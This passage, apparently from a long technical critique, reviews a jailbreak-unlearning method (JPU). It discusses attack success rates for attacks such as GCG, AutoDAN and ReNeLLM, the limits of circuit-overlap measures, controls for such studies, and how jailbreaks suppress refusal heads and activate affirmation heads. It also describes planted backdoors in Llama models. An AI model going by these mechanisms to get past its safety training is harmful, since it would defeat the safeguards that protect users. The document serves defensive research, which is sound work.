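| AIM, AdvExtent | 10.79 | 8.15 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 9.83 | 6.95 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 11.54 | 4.62 | 4.23 | 0.58 | 9.04 | 3.46 | 2.69 | 0.96 |
| GCG, AdvExtent | 4.08 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 0.24 | 3.60 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
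| AutoDAN, AdvBench | 20.77 | 9.23 | 6.54 | 3.46 | 18.65 | 7.88 | 5.96 | 5.77 |
| AutoDAN, AdvExtent | 27.10 | 17.27 | 12.71 | 11.59 | 24.46 | 15.11 | 9.83 | 11.15 |
| Decoding, MaliciousInstruct | 19.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 17.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| MIX-JAIL, AdvB-Short | 21.15 | 14.76 | 8.15 | 4.44 | 16.43 | 15.90 | 14.10 | 12.20 |

On Llama-2, JPU has the lowest rate in every row. It nearly eliminated GCG on AdvBench, where the rate fell from 11.54% to 0.58%. AutoDAN on AdvExtent held up much better, falling only from 27.10% to 11.59%, which is barely below CKU's rate. (The 0.01% for AIM is probably a typo, since one success in 417 questions would be 0.24%.)

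JPU was less effective on Llama-3, where it reduced attack success on MIX-JAIL by about a quarter, from 16.43% to 12.20%, compared with almost four-fifths on Llama-2. CKU and Safe Unlearning (10.79%) both did better than JPU against AutoDAN on AdvExtent. Wang and colleagues report the overlap only for Llama-2, the model on which their method worked best.

MIX-JAIL is not an independent test of JPU. Wang and colleagues built it by combining 1,481 templates and suffixes from six attacks with the 50 questions in AdvB-Short and filtering the results. Five of those six attacks were also used to build JPU's training buffer, which uses the same 50 questions. The ACL version of the paper says that the buffer and the evaluation data do not overlap. That may be true of the exact prompts, but JPU trained on the benchmark's questions and on most of its kinds of attack, whereas Eraser and CKU trained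 on harmful questions without jailbreak templates. Familiarity can't fully explain JPU's results, though, because JPU had the same advantage on Llama-3 and gained little from it. AIM, AutoDAN and the decoding attack are fairer tests because none was in the buffer, and on Llama-2 JPU still did best against all three.

The comparison with other defences has further problems. For every attack except MIX-JAIL, the rates for the untreated models and the other defences are identical to those in the CKU paper, so Wang and colleagues seem to have reused those figures and run only JPU themselves. GCG and AutoDAN search for new prompts, and their success depends on how long the search runs, so the comparison is fair only if both papers used the same search settings. Wang and colleagues also left out the harder version of the decoding attack, which uses no system prompt and usually succeeded even on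 models treated with CKU.

The scoring also favours JPU. Wang and colleagues search the replies for refusal phrases, as the CKU paper does, and JPU trains the model to produce those phrases. A reply that opened with "I cannot fulfill this request" and then gave harmful advice would count as a successful defence. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened often, but a second check by a human or another model would have ruled it out.

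JPU achieved its low rates without damaging the model or making it refuse everything. Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 6.31 to 6.24. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful, wrongful refusals fell from 28.80% to 22.40% for Llama-2 and from 3.20% to 1.60% for Llama-3.

### Where to train, and which parts of the method matter

Wang and colleagues next varied which layers they trained and reported the attack success rate on Llama-2 for three attacks from MIX-JAIL. GPTFuzzer mutates hand-written templates, ReNeLLM rewrites the request and nests it in another task, and Jailbroken is a small collection of hand-written prompts.

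| Layers trained | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | Jailbroken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10.51 | 36.67 | 4.17 | 23.05 |
| 11 to 20 | 1.22 | 24.92 | 15.97 | 13.08 |
| Last four | 3.58 | 17.66 | 18.75 | 10.78 |
| Middle to last (standard JPU) | 0.08 | 12.51 | 3.19 | 6.54 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the averages that jailbreak paths have not fully formed in the early layers, and that disrupting them near the output matters most. This is true of ReNeLLM but not of the other two attacks. Among the three narrower ranges, layers 11 to 20 worked best against GPTFuzzer, and the early layers worked best against Jailbroken. Training layers 0 to 10 brought Jailbroken down to 4.17%, nearly as low as standard JPU, which starts its path in the middle of the model.

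The averages hide this because they appear to be weighted by the number of templates. Jailbroken has only 24 of the 980 templates in this comparison, so it contributes about 2% of the average, and its rates are less certain than the others. Still, if the best layers to train differ between attacks, an overlap curve averaged over attacks can't show where any one of them was stopped. A curve that starts around layer 10 also leaves out the layers where training worked best against Jailbroken.

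JPU does worst against ReNeLLM, which supplies 475 of the benchmark's 1,481 templates and still succeeds 12.51% of the time. If filtering removed prompts evenly across attacks, ReNeLLM would account for about 4.0 of the 4.44 percentage points of attack success that remain after JPU.

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of JPU at a time and tested each variant on Llama-2 with MIX-JAIL. The untreated model's ASR on this benchmark is 21.15%.

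| Version of JPU | ASR (%) | Average utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask of the same size | 20.0 | 56.4 |
| Fixed attack buffer | 7.9 | 57.6 |
| SNIP in place of the flow score | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| No utility loss | 5.1 | 56.0 |
| No safety-anchor loss | 4.9 | 57.0 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 57.6 |

The choice of neurons makes by far the largest difference. When Wang and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons, the model was almost as vulnerable as before. They take this as confirmation that their method finds the right path, but there is a simpler explanation. A very small random sample will contain few neurons with much effect on the output, while the flow score selects neurons with a strong effect on "Sure". Refusal training may need influential neurons, but not the particular ones that carry jailbreaks. A better control would train equally influential neurons chosen on ordinary prompts.

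Random selection does much better in some other unlearning experiments. GCG succeeded against CKU 2.16% of the time when the neurons were chosen at random, compared with 1.20% when they were chosen with SNIP. CKU freezes the chosen neurons and trains the rest, so even a random choice leaves plenty of useful neurons to train. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes an experiment in which changing randomly selected regions of a model removed knowledge just as well as changing regions chosen for their link to that knowledge.

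*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that the best place to train need not be where a model stores something. In its experiments, a model learned invented facts through a known set of parameters, and a localisation score identified those parameters almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Yet the storage location matched the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. In a separate test, the parameters selected for two closely related unlearning objectives had an IoU of only about 0.14. By the same logic, JPU's success in training certain neurons is weak evidence that those neurons carry the jailbreak.

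SNIP gave a higher ASR than the flow score, at 7.7% against 4.4%. This isn't evidence that tracing a path helps, since both methods score each component separately. Removing the safety-anchor loss raised the ASR by only half a percentage point, even though Wang and colleagues had given that loss four times the weight of the others to prioritise repairing the internal circuitry. Nearly all of JPU's effect on ASR therefore comes from refusal training on well-chosen prompts and neurons.

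Updating the attack buffer during training helped more, and it produced some of the best evidence that JPU generalises. When Wang and colleagues filled the buffer only with code-wrapping attacks, the success rate of GPTFuzzer, a template attack that works quite differently, still fell from 16.4% to 0.6%. With a fixed buffer of the same prompts, it fell only to 13.2%. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack in which a model develops its own strategies, was harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 63.7% to 30.0% with code-wrapping prompts alone, and to 12.7% with all three kinds of attack in the buffer. Code-wrapping and template attacks may share a mechanism that JPU disrupts, or the training may have made the model more willing to refuse harmful requests in general.

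### Does lower overlap mean evasion or repair?

Wang and colleagues take a low overlap between jailbreaks and direct harmful requests as a sign of evasion in the Eraser model, because jailbreaks use parameters that unlearning missed, but as a sign of repair in the JPU model. The Eraser model's overlap is too low when they measure it with SNIP and too high when they measure it with IGI.

The paper's account can be made consistent if the layer where paths join matters. On this view, a jailbreak causes harm when its path joins the harmful path near the output, so less overlap there is an improvement, whatever happens in earlier layers. The attack success rates on MIX-JAIL, 4.44% for JPU and 14.76% for Eraser, fit this interpretation. If the jailbreaks had reached the same answers by a new route, the overlap would have fallen but the attacks would have kept working.

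That is a reasonable defence of the result in the late layers, but it is weaker for the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues treated low overlap as the problem and JPU's overlap is even lower. It also relies on the ASR to distinguish repair from evasion, so the overlap alone adds little to the case. Llama-3 would be a useful test because JPU barely protected it against MIX-JAIL. If its overlap fell as far as Llama-2's did, a fall in overlap would be poor evidence of repair.

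### Circularity

Wang and colleagues also judge JPU by nearly the same kind of score that guides its training. They choose which neurons to retrain using the flow score, a substitute for IGI that takes less compute, and then use IGI to measure how far the jailbreak circuit has changed. They name "Sure" as the target when they describe the mask, and name no other target for the overlap measurement. The retrained neurons are the ones most likely to drop out of the jailbreak circuit, so some fall in overlap would be unsurprising even if the model could still reach the harmful answer another way.

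*LACUNA* (2026), a paper on testing methods that locate knowledge in a model, raises a similar objection. If researchers use one attribution method to define where knowledge is, and then judge another method against that definition, they learn only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* avoids this by setting where the knowledge will be stored before the model is trained on the data. Nobody can do this for jailbreaks in an existing model, but researchers can check a circuit by intervening on it. For JPU, they could restore the original activations of the retrained neurons and see whether the jailbreaks work again.

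The circularity is only partial. The flow score determines which neurons to train, but JPU's losses don't include the score or the IoU. The flow score and IGI also differ enough that a fall in one doesn't guarantee a fall in the other. The overlap result could therefore have turned out differently, so it deserves some weight, though less than an independent measure.

### Could refusal training explain the result?

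JPU trains the model to begin its reply to a jailbreak with a refusal. This makes "Sure" less likely as the first word, which could change a circuit traced to "Sure" without affecting what the model knows. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) provides evidence that safety training often works this way. In the Llama and Gemma models it examined, safety training changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens much more than those of later tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes this as a known property of current models.

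Tracing circuits from the output can favour late components over the layers where models look up facts. Guo and colleagues found that attribution patching had this bias in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. A large change in how replies begin could therefore appear in a traced circuit and be hard to distinguish from forgetting, even if the stored facts remained intact.

Refusal training alone can also greatly reduce ASR. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train models to prefer refusals to harmful answers, which typically lowered ASRs to about 5% to 10%. The models and attacks differ from those in the JPU experiments, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but JPU's 4.44% is not low enough by itself to show that JPU removed a mechanism.

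The best reply to this objection is that ordinary refusal training doesn't reproduce JPU's results. On Llama-2, Wang and colleagues found that RSFT, an existing method that fine-tunes models to refuse jailbreaks, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on MIX-JAIL only to 15.20% and raised wrongful refusals on XSTest from 28.80% to 36.42%. JPU did much better on both. JPU with a random mask is a closer comparison because it used the same refusal loss, and it still left the ASR at 20.0%.

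But JPU may just be a more effective form of refusal training, aimed at more influential neurons and at prompts the model still gets wrong. One could test this by training Llama-2 on the same changing set of prompts with the refusal and utility losses, but without the mask or the safety anchor, and measuring the overlap. If the overlap fell about as far as it did with JPU, the lower curve would probably reflect a change in how the model opens its replies rather than the repair of a particular path.

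## What a fall in overlap can mean, and tests of the measure

The overlap between a jailbreak circuit and a harmful circuit can fall because unlearning removed components that both relied on, but it can also fall while the jailbreak works exactly as before. IoU alone does not distinguish these cases. Experiments on simpler tasks also show that IoU does not reliably indicate whether two circuits perform the same function.

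### Four explanations for the same fall

In the earlier example, each circuit keeps 550 of the 11,008 neurons in a layer. If the harmful and jailbreak circuits share 275 neurons in the original model (an IoU of 0.33) and 110 in the erased model (0.11), at least four different changes could have caused the fall.

Unlearning may have disabled all 275 shared neurons. The rule still requires 550 neurons per circuit, so 275 neurons that used to rank lower replace them in each circuit. If the two sets of replacements share 110 neurons, the IoU is 0.11. To test this, researchers could ablate the 275 originally shared neurons in both models. The harmful answers should disappear in the original model, and little should change in the erased one. Restoring those neurons' original activations in the erased model should bring the answers back.

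Alternatively, the jailbreak may now rely on different neurons. The harmful circuit stays the same, but in the jailbreak circuit 165 of the shared neurons are replaced by others elsewhere in the layer. The attack may succeed as often as before. Ablating the 165 replacements would identify this case, because it should stop the attack in the erased model and have much less effect in the original.

Overlap could also fall because the harmful circuit, traced on direct requests, changed while the jailbreak circuit stayed the same. If the model now refuses plain harmful questions, the neurons with the most influence on "Sure" may be ones that suppress it. SNIP and the flow score both ignore the sign of a neuron's effect, so they would include these neurons in the harmful circuit just as they would neurons that promote "Sure". Keeping the signs of the scores would help to detect this, as would tracing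 the text of a harmful answer instead of "Sure". JPU's refusal training may have lowered the overlap in this way.

Finally, both circuits may have faded. If most scores shrink towards zero, their order depends largely on which prompts the researchers used, but the top-5% rule still returns 550 neurons. Suppose 90 neurons still stand out in both circuits and the other 460 in each are selected by chance. The circuits will then share about 109 neurons, and the IoU is again 0.11. Researchers can check for this by computing each circuit twice, from separate halves of the prompts, because the two versions will not match if the circuit is mostly noise.

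Comparing each circuit with its counterpart in the original model separates the four cases in this example:

| What changed | Harmful circuit, before and after | Jailbreak circuit, before and after | Harmful and jailbreak circuits, both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons disabled | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Jailbreak moved | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Direct request moved | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Both circuits faded | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

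Real models will rarely show such clear patterns, because several of these changes can happen at once. The first row would look the same if half the neurons in each circuit had been replaced by others that work equally well. Only an intervention such as ablation can rule that out.

Overlap can also stay the same when unlearning has weakened a mechanism. Suppose three neurons have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the circuit keeps the top two. If unlearning halves every score, or even cuts every score by 99%, the circuit still contains the same two neurons and the IoU doesn't change. Researchers would therefore miss unlearning that weakened a mechanism evenly, unless they also reported the size of the scores or the effect of ablating the circuit.

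Scores can also shrink without the mechanism becoming weaker. If a score is based on the probability p of a token, its gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. A model that has become unlikely to output "Sure" could therefore have scores about 250 times smaller even if all its earlier components are intact. Basing the score on the logit instead avoids this particular problem.

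### Overlap and faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap between two circuits predicts that they can do the same job, using GPT-2 small and six simple tasks. In the best known task, indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and John gave something away, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. The other tasks involved gendered pronouns after job titles, end years later than a start year, the countries of capital cities, verb agreement, and the categories things belong to (hypernymy). They added three close variants of these tasks so that some pairs would probably share a mechanism.

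For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. For every pair of circuits, they calculated the IoU and ran each circuit on the other's task, replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt. If the model solves both tasks in the same way, each circuit should perform well on the other's task.

IoU correlated strongly with this cross-task faithfulness, at 0.86 when the researchers counted components and 0.83 when they counted connections. But the extremes are easy to predict, since circuits with almost nothing in common will rarely perform each other's tasks and identical circuits always will. At moderate values, IoU predicted cross-task faithfulness poorly. The circuits for capitals and hypernymy had a component IoU of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, where 1 means as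 good as the task's own circuit, while the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. Two variants of the year task had a similar IoU, 0.64, and each variant's circuit worked well on the other.

A symmetric measure can't capture a one-way relationship like the one between capitals and hypernymy, so Hanna and colleagues also tried a one-way measure, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. It reflected the broad reach of the large hypernymy circuit, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

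IoU is also limited because it counts every component equally. One automatically discovered circuit for indirect object identification included at least 90% of the components in a circuit other researchers had found by hand, but it recovered none of the model's performance. A circuit for verb agreement failed, probably because it lacked one crucial connection, from the input to the first MLP.

These results come from a very small model, and the same correlations may not hold for neurons in a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Researchers could still run the same test on the larger model. They could keep only the jailbreak circuit active and see whether it still produces harmful answers to direct requests, then keep only the harmful circuit active and test it on jailbreak prompts.

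### Several circuits for one behaviour

Later work has shown that even circuits for the same task in the same model can share few connections. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared 96, an IoU of 4.1%, about twice the level expected by chance.

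The penalty was meant to find dissimilar circuits, so 4.1% is not a typical figure. But circuits also changed for more trivial reasons. Edge attribution patching found different connections when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts, and another method gave different results when the order in which it examined attention heads changed. With a third method, the least similar pair of runs had an IoU of 0.34 when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution, and 0.06 when it only had to get the answer right. Circuits traced to a single token such as "Sure" could be unstable for the same reason.

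Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no unique mechanism. In their results, twenty circuits found with the penalty shared only 11 connections, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Yet those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. So even if IoU falls from 0.33 to 0.11 after unlearning, the most important part of the mechanism could still be shared.

The researchers narrowed the 11 connections down to three, which achieved 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Ablating shared components one at a time would therefore have made them all seem unimportant.

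In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to comparing jailbreaks with direct requests, because they kept the task the same and changed the kind of input. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and the inputs ranged from rare to common words. They extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of small open models, with three separate extractions for each kind of input.

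In the largest model, circuits for different kinds of input had an average IoU of 0.37, only slightly below the 0.39 for repeated extractions for the same kind of input. Without that comparison, 0.37 would look like evidence of different mechanisms. Across all five models, changing the kind of input lowered the IoU by just 0.01 to 0.03.

The researchers then tested whether even this small difference mattered, and found that the circuits did the same thing despite it. They took the connections that appeared only in one circuit, such as the one for rare words, added them to the core that all the circuits shared, and tested the result on every kind of input. The added connections improved performance on the other kinds of input 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

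To check that their analysis could detect a difference when one exists, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the same analysis correctly found differences in both structure and function. This makes the negative result on copying more convincing, and a study of jailbreaks could include a similar check.

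Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The median pair of circuits had an IoU of 4%, and the circuits didn't behave interchangeably. The most common result (41.1%) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) in the late layers.

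The difference in methods helps reconcile the two studies. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method throughout, while Mahale varied the method, the kind of ablation, the measure of success and the size of the circuit, from 10 connections to 10,000, so it isn't surprising that circuits built so differently do different things. Comparing two models with identical settings avoids much of this variation, but switching methods, as Wang and colleagues did between SNIP and IGI, does not.

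### Stability across prompts and seeds

The IoU between repeats of the same search limits how much overlap to expect between a jailbreak and a direct request, and it varies widely between studies. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an average IoU of 0.56 when the prompts were resampled. Circuits were less stable in larger models, and instruction tuning made little difference. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two draws of examples gave IoUs of 0.58 for circuits behind sycophancy and 0.77 for another behaviour in Gemma-2-2B. The steering vectors built from those circuits were nearly the same each time, so the instability had little practical effect.

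Other circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models distinguish living from non-living things, found IoUs between 0.8 and 1.0 across three seeds, even with different prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method designed for stability that averaged 0.973 across 40 seeds, though on image classification rather than language. Circuits are therefore not always unstable, but a study of jailbreaks has to measure the stability of its own circuits rather than borrow a figure from other work.

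*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends tracing each one separately. A role-play jailbreak differs from a direct request in its template, so averaging over several kinds of attack could blur circuits that are clear individually.

### How ordinary training changes circuits

Unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, so a change in circuits is informative only if it exceeds what other fine-tuning would cause. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. A second version of SFT adds written reasoning before the decision to answer or refuse. ORPO trains the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. All three methods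 started from the same base models and used similar training data, though ORPO's data differed somewhat because it needed pairs of answers.

The researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLPs with the most effect on refusal. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, an MLP in layer 31 dominated, and after ORPO the effect was spread across several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components, while training with reasoning concentrated it in a few MLPs. In Qwen, refusal depended mainly on MLPs after every method.

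None of these methods is designed to erase knowledge, yet they left the models with different refusal circuits and very different resistance to attack. On one set of jailbreaks, attacks on Gemma succeeded 44.2% of the time after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO. A new circuit and a lower success rate can therefore appear together without any unlearning, even though someone might take that combination as evidence that unlearning had worked.

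The comparison has limits as a benchmark for IoU. Nguyen and colleagues traced refusal rather than harmful answers, and they measured differences in the effects of components rather than overlap. They also used one training seed, so it is unclear how much two runs of the same method would differ. When they resampled the prompts, the ranking of components was very stable in some models and unstable in others. For Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.93 after training with reasoning but only 0.39 after ORPO. Some of the apparent differences between methods could therefore be noise from the choice of prompts.

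Tigges and colleagues (2024), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, followed two circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They found that the overall algorithm remained stable even though the components that carried it out fluctuated. IoU would register those fluctuations as a change.

### Evidence that circuits carry information

Circuits are still meaningful despite these problems. Mahale's circuits overlapped about 45 times as much as random ones would, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their circuits outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size. Two studies from 2026 also use circuits to predict or control what a model does.

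Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict which facts a model would find hard to forget. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to unlearn some of them. They ran a standard unlearning method several times to find facts that it consistently erased and facts that consistently survived. From the original model, they then extracted one reference circuit for the easy facts and one for the hard ones. The score for any other fact is

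CUD = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

where s_E is the similarity of its circuit to the easy reference and s_H is the similarity to the hard one. CUD stands for Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty. A fact with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, which predicts that it will be fairly easy to forget.

The researchers used the scores to build easier and harder sets of facts and applied four unlearning methods to each. The benchmark's normal set averaged 57.8, the easy set 61.1 and the hard set 43.7, where higher scores mean better forgetting. When they measured similarity with IoU, the hard set still dropped by 12.8 points and the easy set gained 3.7, so circuit overlap was informative about unlearning in this experiment.

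The circuits also differed in a plausible way, with those for easy facts relying more on connections between early and middle MLPs, and those for hard facts relying more on late layers and direct connections to the output. Text length didn't explain the scores. It is less clear how much the circuits add to simpler signals, such as how well the model had memorised each fact. The reference circuits also come from one of the four unlearning methods tested, although the hard set was harder for the other three as well. The result concerns circuits for invented biographies, traced before unlearning, so it doesn't show that a lower IoU after unlearning means harmful knowledge is gone.

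In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from ablation. They planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that a hidden trigger in the prompt would produce a chosen behaviour. They then trained a mask to find a small set of neurons whose removal would disable the backdoor while leaving other behaviour unchanged.

One trigger made the model refuse ordinary requests. Ablating 0.42% of the neurons cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to zero on the kind of question used to find the circuit, and from 100% to 0.4% on questions from a different dataset. The model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. Another trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, which is closer to a jailbreak. Ablating 0.13% of the neurons cut that trigger's success rate on new questions from 96.1% to 5.5%.

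The search method partly guarantees the first result on familiar questions, because it looks for neurons whose removal disables the backdoor. The results on new questions are better evidence that the circuit matters. Still, a backdoor just added through brief fine-tuning may be unusually easy to isolate. A jailbreak exploits abilities that the model acquired over its whole training, which could be spread much more widely through the model.

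*SafeSeek* also shows that a circuit's size can depend on how the circuit is defined. Removing 0.42% of the neurons was enough to disable the refusal backdoor, but the circuit that could reproduce the backdoor by itself contained about 1.7%. If two teams studied the same behaviour, one looking for necessary components and the other for sufficient ones, they could find circuits of such different sizes that their IoU would be low even if neither had made a mistake.

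### Controls for a study of overlap

A convincing study of overlap in erased models would need at least five controls.

**A chance baseline.** If a layer has N neurons and the two circuits contain K and n of them, the probability that they share exactly k by chance is

P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Hanna and colleagues used this formula to test their overlaps for significance. Circuit size has to stay fixed in such comparisons. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, conclusions drawn from real circuits seemed less consistent than those drawn from random ones, but the order reversed once he compared circuits of equal size.

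Chance overlap is easy to exceed, so the study should also report the IoU between repeated extractions, which is the practical maximum. If chance IoU is 0.026 and repeated extractions reach 0.39, an IoU of 0.33 is more than four-fifths of the way from chance to that maximum. If repeated extractions reach 0.80, the same IoU is only about two-fifths of the way.

Tracing both circuits in the original model, before unlearning, shows whether the overlap fell and which circuit changed. Repeats matter here too, because a fall of 0.05 means little if two extractions from the original model differ by more than that.

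A **model fine-tuned on harmless data** shows how much the overlap changes when training has nothing to do with forgetting. The training should match the unlearning run in length, learning rate and the weights it can change. Harmless data can still affect safety. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 low-rank (LoRA) runs on seven chat models. Compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points. Data for narrow tasks mostly had little effect. A study could include both kinds of data, with several seeds for each, since runs that differed only in their seed varied by up to 26 points.

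**Ablation of the shared part.** If the neurons common to both circuits are responsible for the harmful behaviour, removing them from the original model should stop both direct requests and jailbreaks from producing it. Researchers should remove these neurons as a group, since the three-connection circuit in GPT-2 shows how one component can compensate for the loss of another. They also need to remove other sets of the same size for comparison. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, removing the 20 top-ranked parts of the circuit cut GPT-2's accuracy to 1.9%, while two control removals left it at 87.1% and 93.2%.

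General ability needs checking at the same time, because ablation can stop a backdoor from working by breaking the model as a whole. In one variant of *SafeSeek*, ablation reduced the backdoor's success to zero, but the model's mathematics score also fell from 72.5% to zero.

**Held-out attacks.** Researchers should trace the circuits on some attacks and test their conclusions on others that use both new questions and new templates. Even a planted backdoor can be harder to remove outside the data used to find it. In *SafeSeek*, ablating a backdoor that made Llama mislabel news articles left it with a success rate of 15.2% on the original dataset and 30.1% on a different one. For jailbreaks, the held-out set should include a kind of attack that works differently from those used in unlearning. If the overlap falls only for familiar attacks, the model may have learned to recognise their templates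 while keeping a mechanism that a new attack could use.

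## Circuit studies of different jailbreak attacks

Wang and colleagues measured the overlap after JPU and averaged it over all the attacks in their benchmark. This average is easy to interpret only if the attacks work in much the same way inside the model, because disrupting the mechanism behind one attack should then disrupt the others and lower the overlap for all of them. If each attack produces harmful answers through its own mechanism, the average can fall while some attacks still work as before.

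Several teams have traced jailbreaks in models that have not undergone unlearning. They disagree about how much the attacks have in common, partly because they study different stages, from how the model processes a disguised request to how it generates the answer.

### Refusal and affirmation heads

The broadest comparison is JailbreakScope (He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), an earlier version of which was posted as *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It tests seven attacks on five models: two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3-8B, and two sizes of Vicuna, a family of chat models fine-tuned from Llama. The attacks are GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception, which places the request in a story within a story.

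To find the components that matter for refusal, He and colleagues score every attention head and MLP by

refusal score = F(x) · u_refuse − F(x) · u_comply

Here F(x) is the component's output on prompt x. The model uses the vectors u_refuse and u_comply to turn the residual stream into logits for a refusal token and a compliance token ("Sorry" and "Sure" in Llama-2-7B). A head that raises the logit of "Sorry" by 3 and that of "Sure" by 1 has a score of 2. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to affirmative answers to harmless ones. The same two heads contributed most in Vicuna-7B.

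The researchers then measured how active the two heads were under each attack. The table scales the refusal head's activity so that 1 is its average on direct harmful requests, and the affirmation head's so that 1 is its average on harmless requests.

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B, refusal | Llama-2-7B, affirmation | Vicuna-7B, refusal | Vicuna-7B, affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
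| Harmless requests | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

In all 35 combinations of attack and model, the affirmation head was more active than on direct harmful requests. The refusal head stayed at 98% or more of its normal level in 8 of the combinations, so He et al.'s own figures contradict their conclusion that every attack also suppresses this head. GCG and PAIR left it almost unchanged in Llama-2-7B, as did four attacks in Vicuna-7B. *HARC* likewise found that PAIR left the refusal signal active in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN hardly activated the affirmation head and only partly suppressed the refusal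 head, yet it still succeeded 23% of the time.

He and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal states. In Llama-2-7B, the probes were nearly 99% accurate from about layer 10 onwards. ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception jailbreaks looked harmless to the probes through the last layer, while AutoDAN and PAIR jailbreaks looked harmful by the end. Jailbreaks that looked more harmless also tended to shift the two heads further towards affirmation, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 across the five models.

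He and colleagues take this correlation as a sign of a general mechanism, but some of it may come from how they chose the refusal and compliance tokens. They took these tokens from the probe's own direction, so a head that promotes them will also tend to move the model's state along that direction. The samples also seem small. If the reported p-values (0.0002 to 0.0008) come from the standard test, they imply only about 15 to 30 data points per model.

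A bigger shift from refusal to affirmation activity in the heads doesn't reliably mean a more successful attack. Across the seven attacks, the shift (affirmation activity minus refusal activity) correlates with attack success rate at 0.88 in Llama-2-7B and also correlates positively in the other two Llama models, but the correlation is −0.63 in Vicuna-7B and −0.38 in Vicuna-13B. Seven attacks is a small sample, but the change of sign suggests that these heads don't explain why attacks succeed in Vicuna.

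The refusal score also counts only what a component adds directly to the two logits. A head in layer 5 that controlled the refusal head in layer 21 would score close to zero. This is partly why He and colleagues found the important components in the later layers, and their circuit analysis would miss most differences between attacks in earlier layers.

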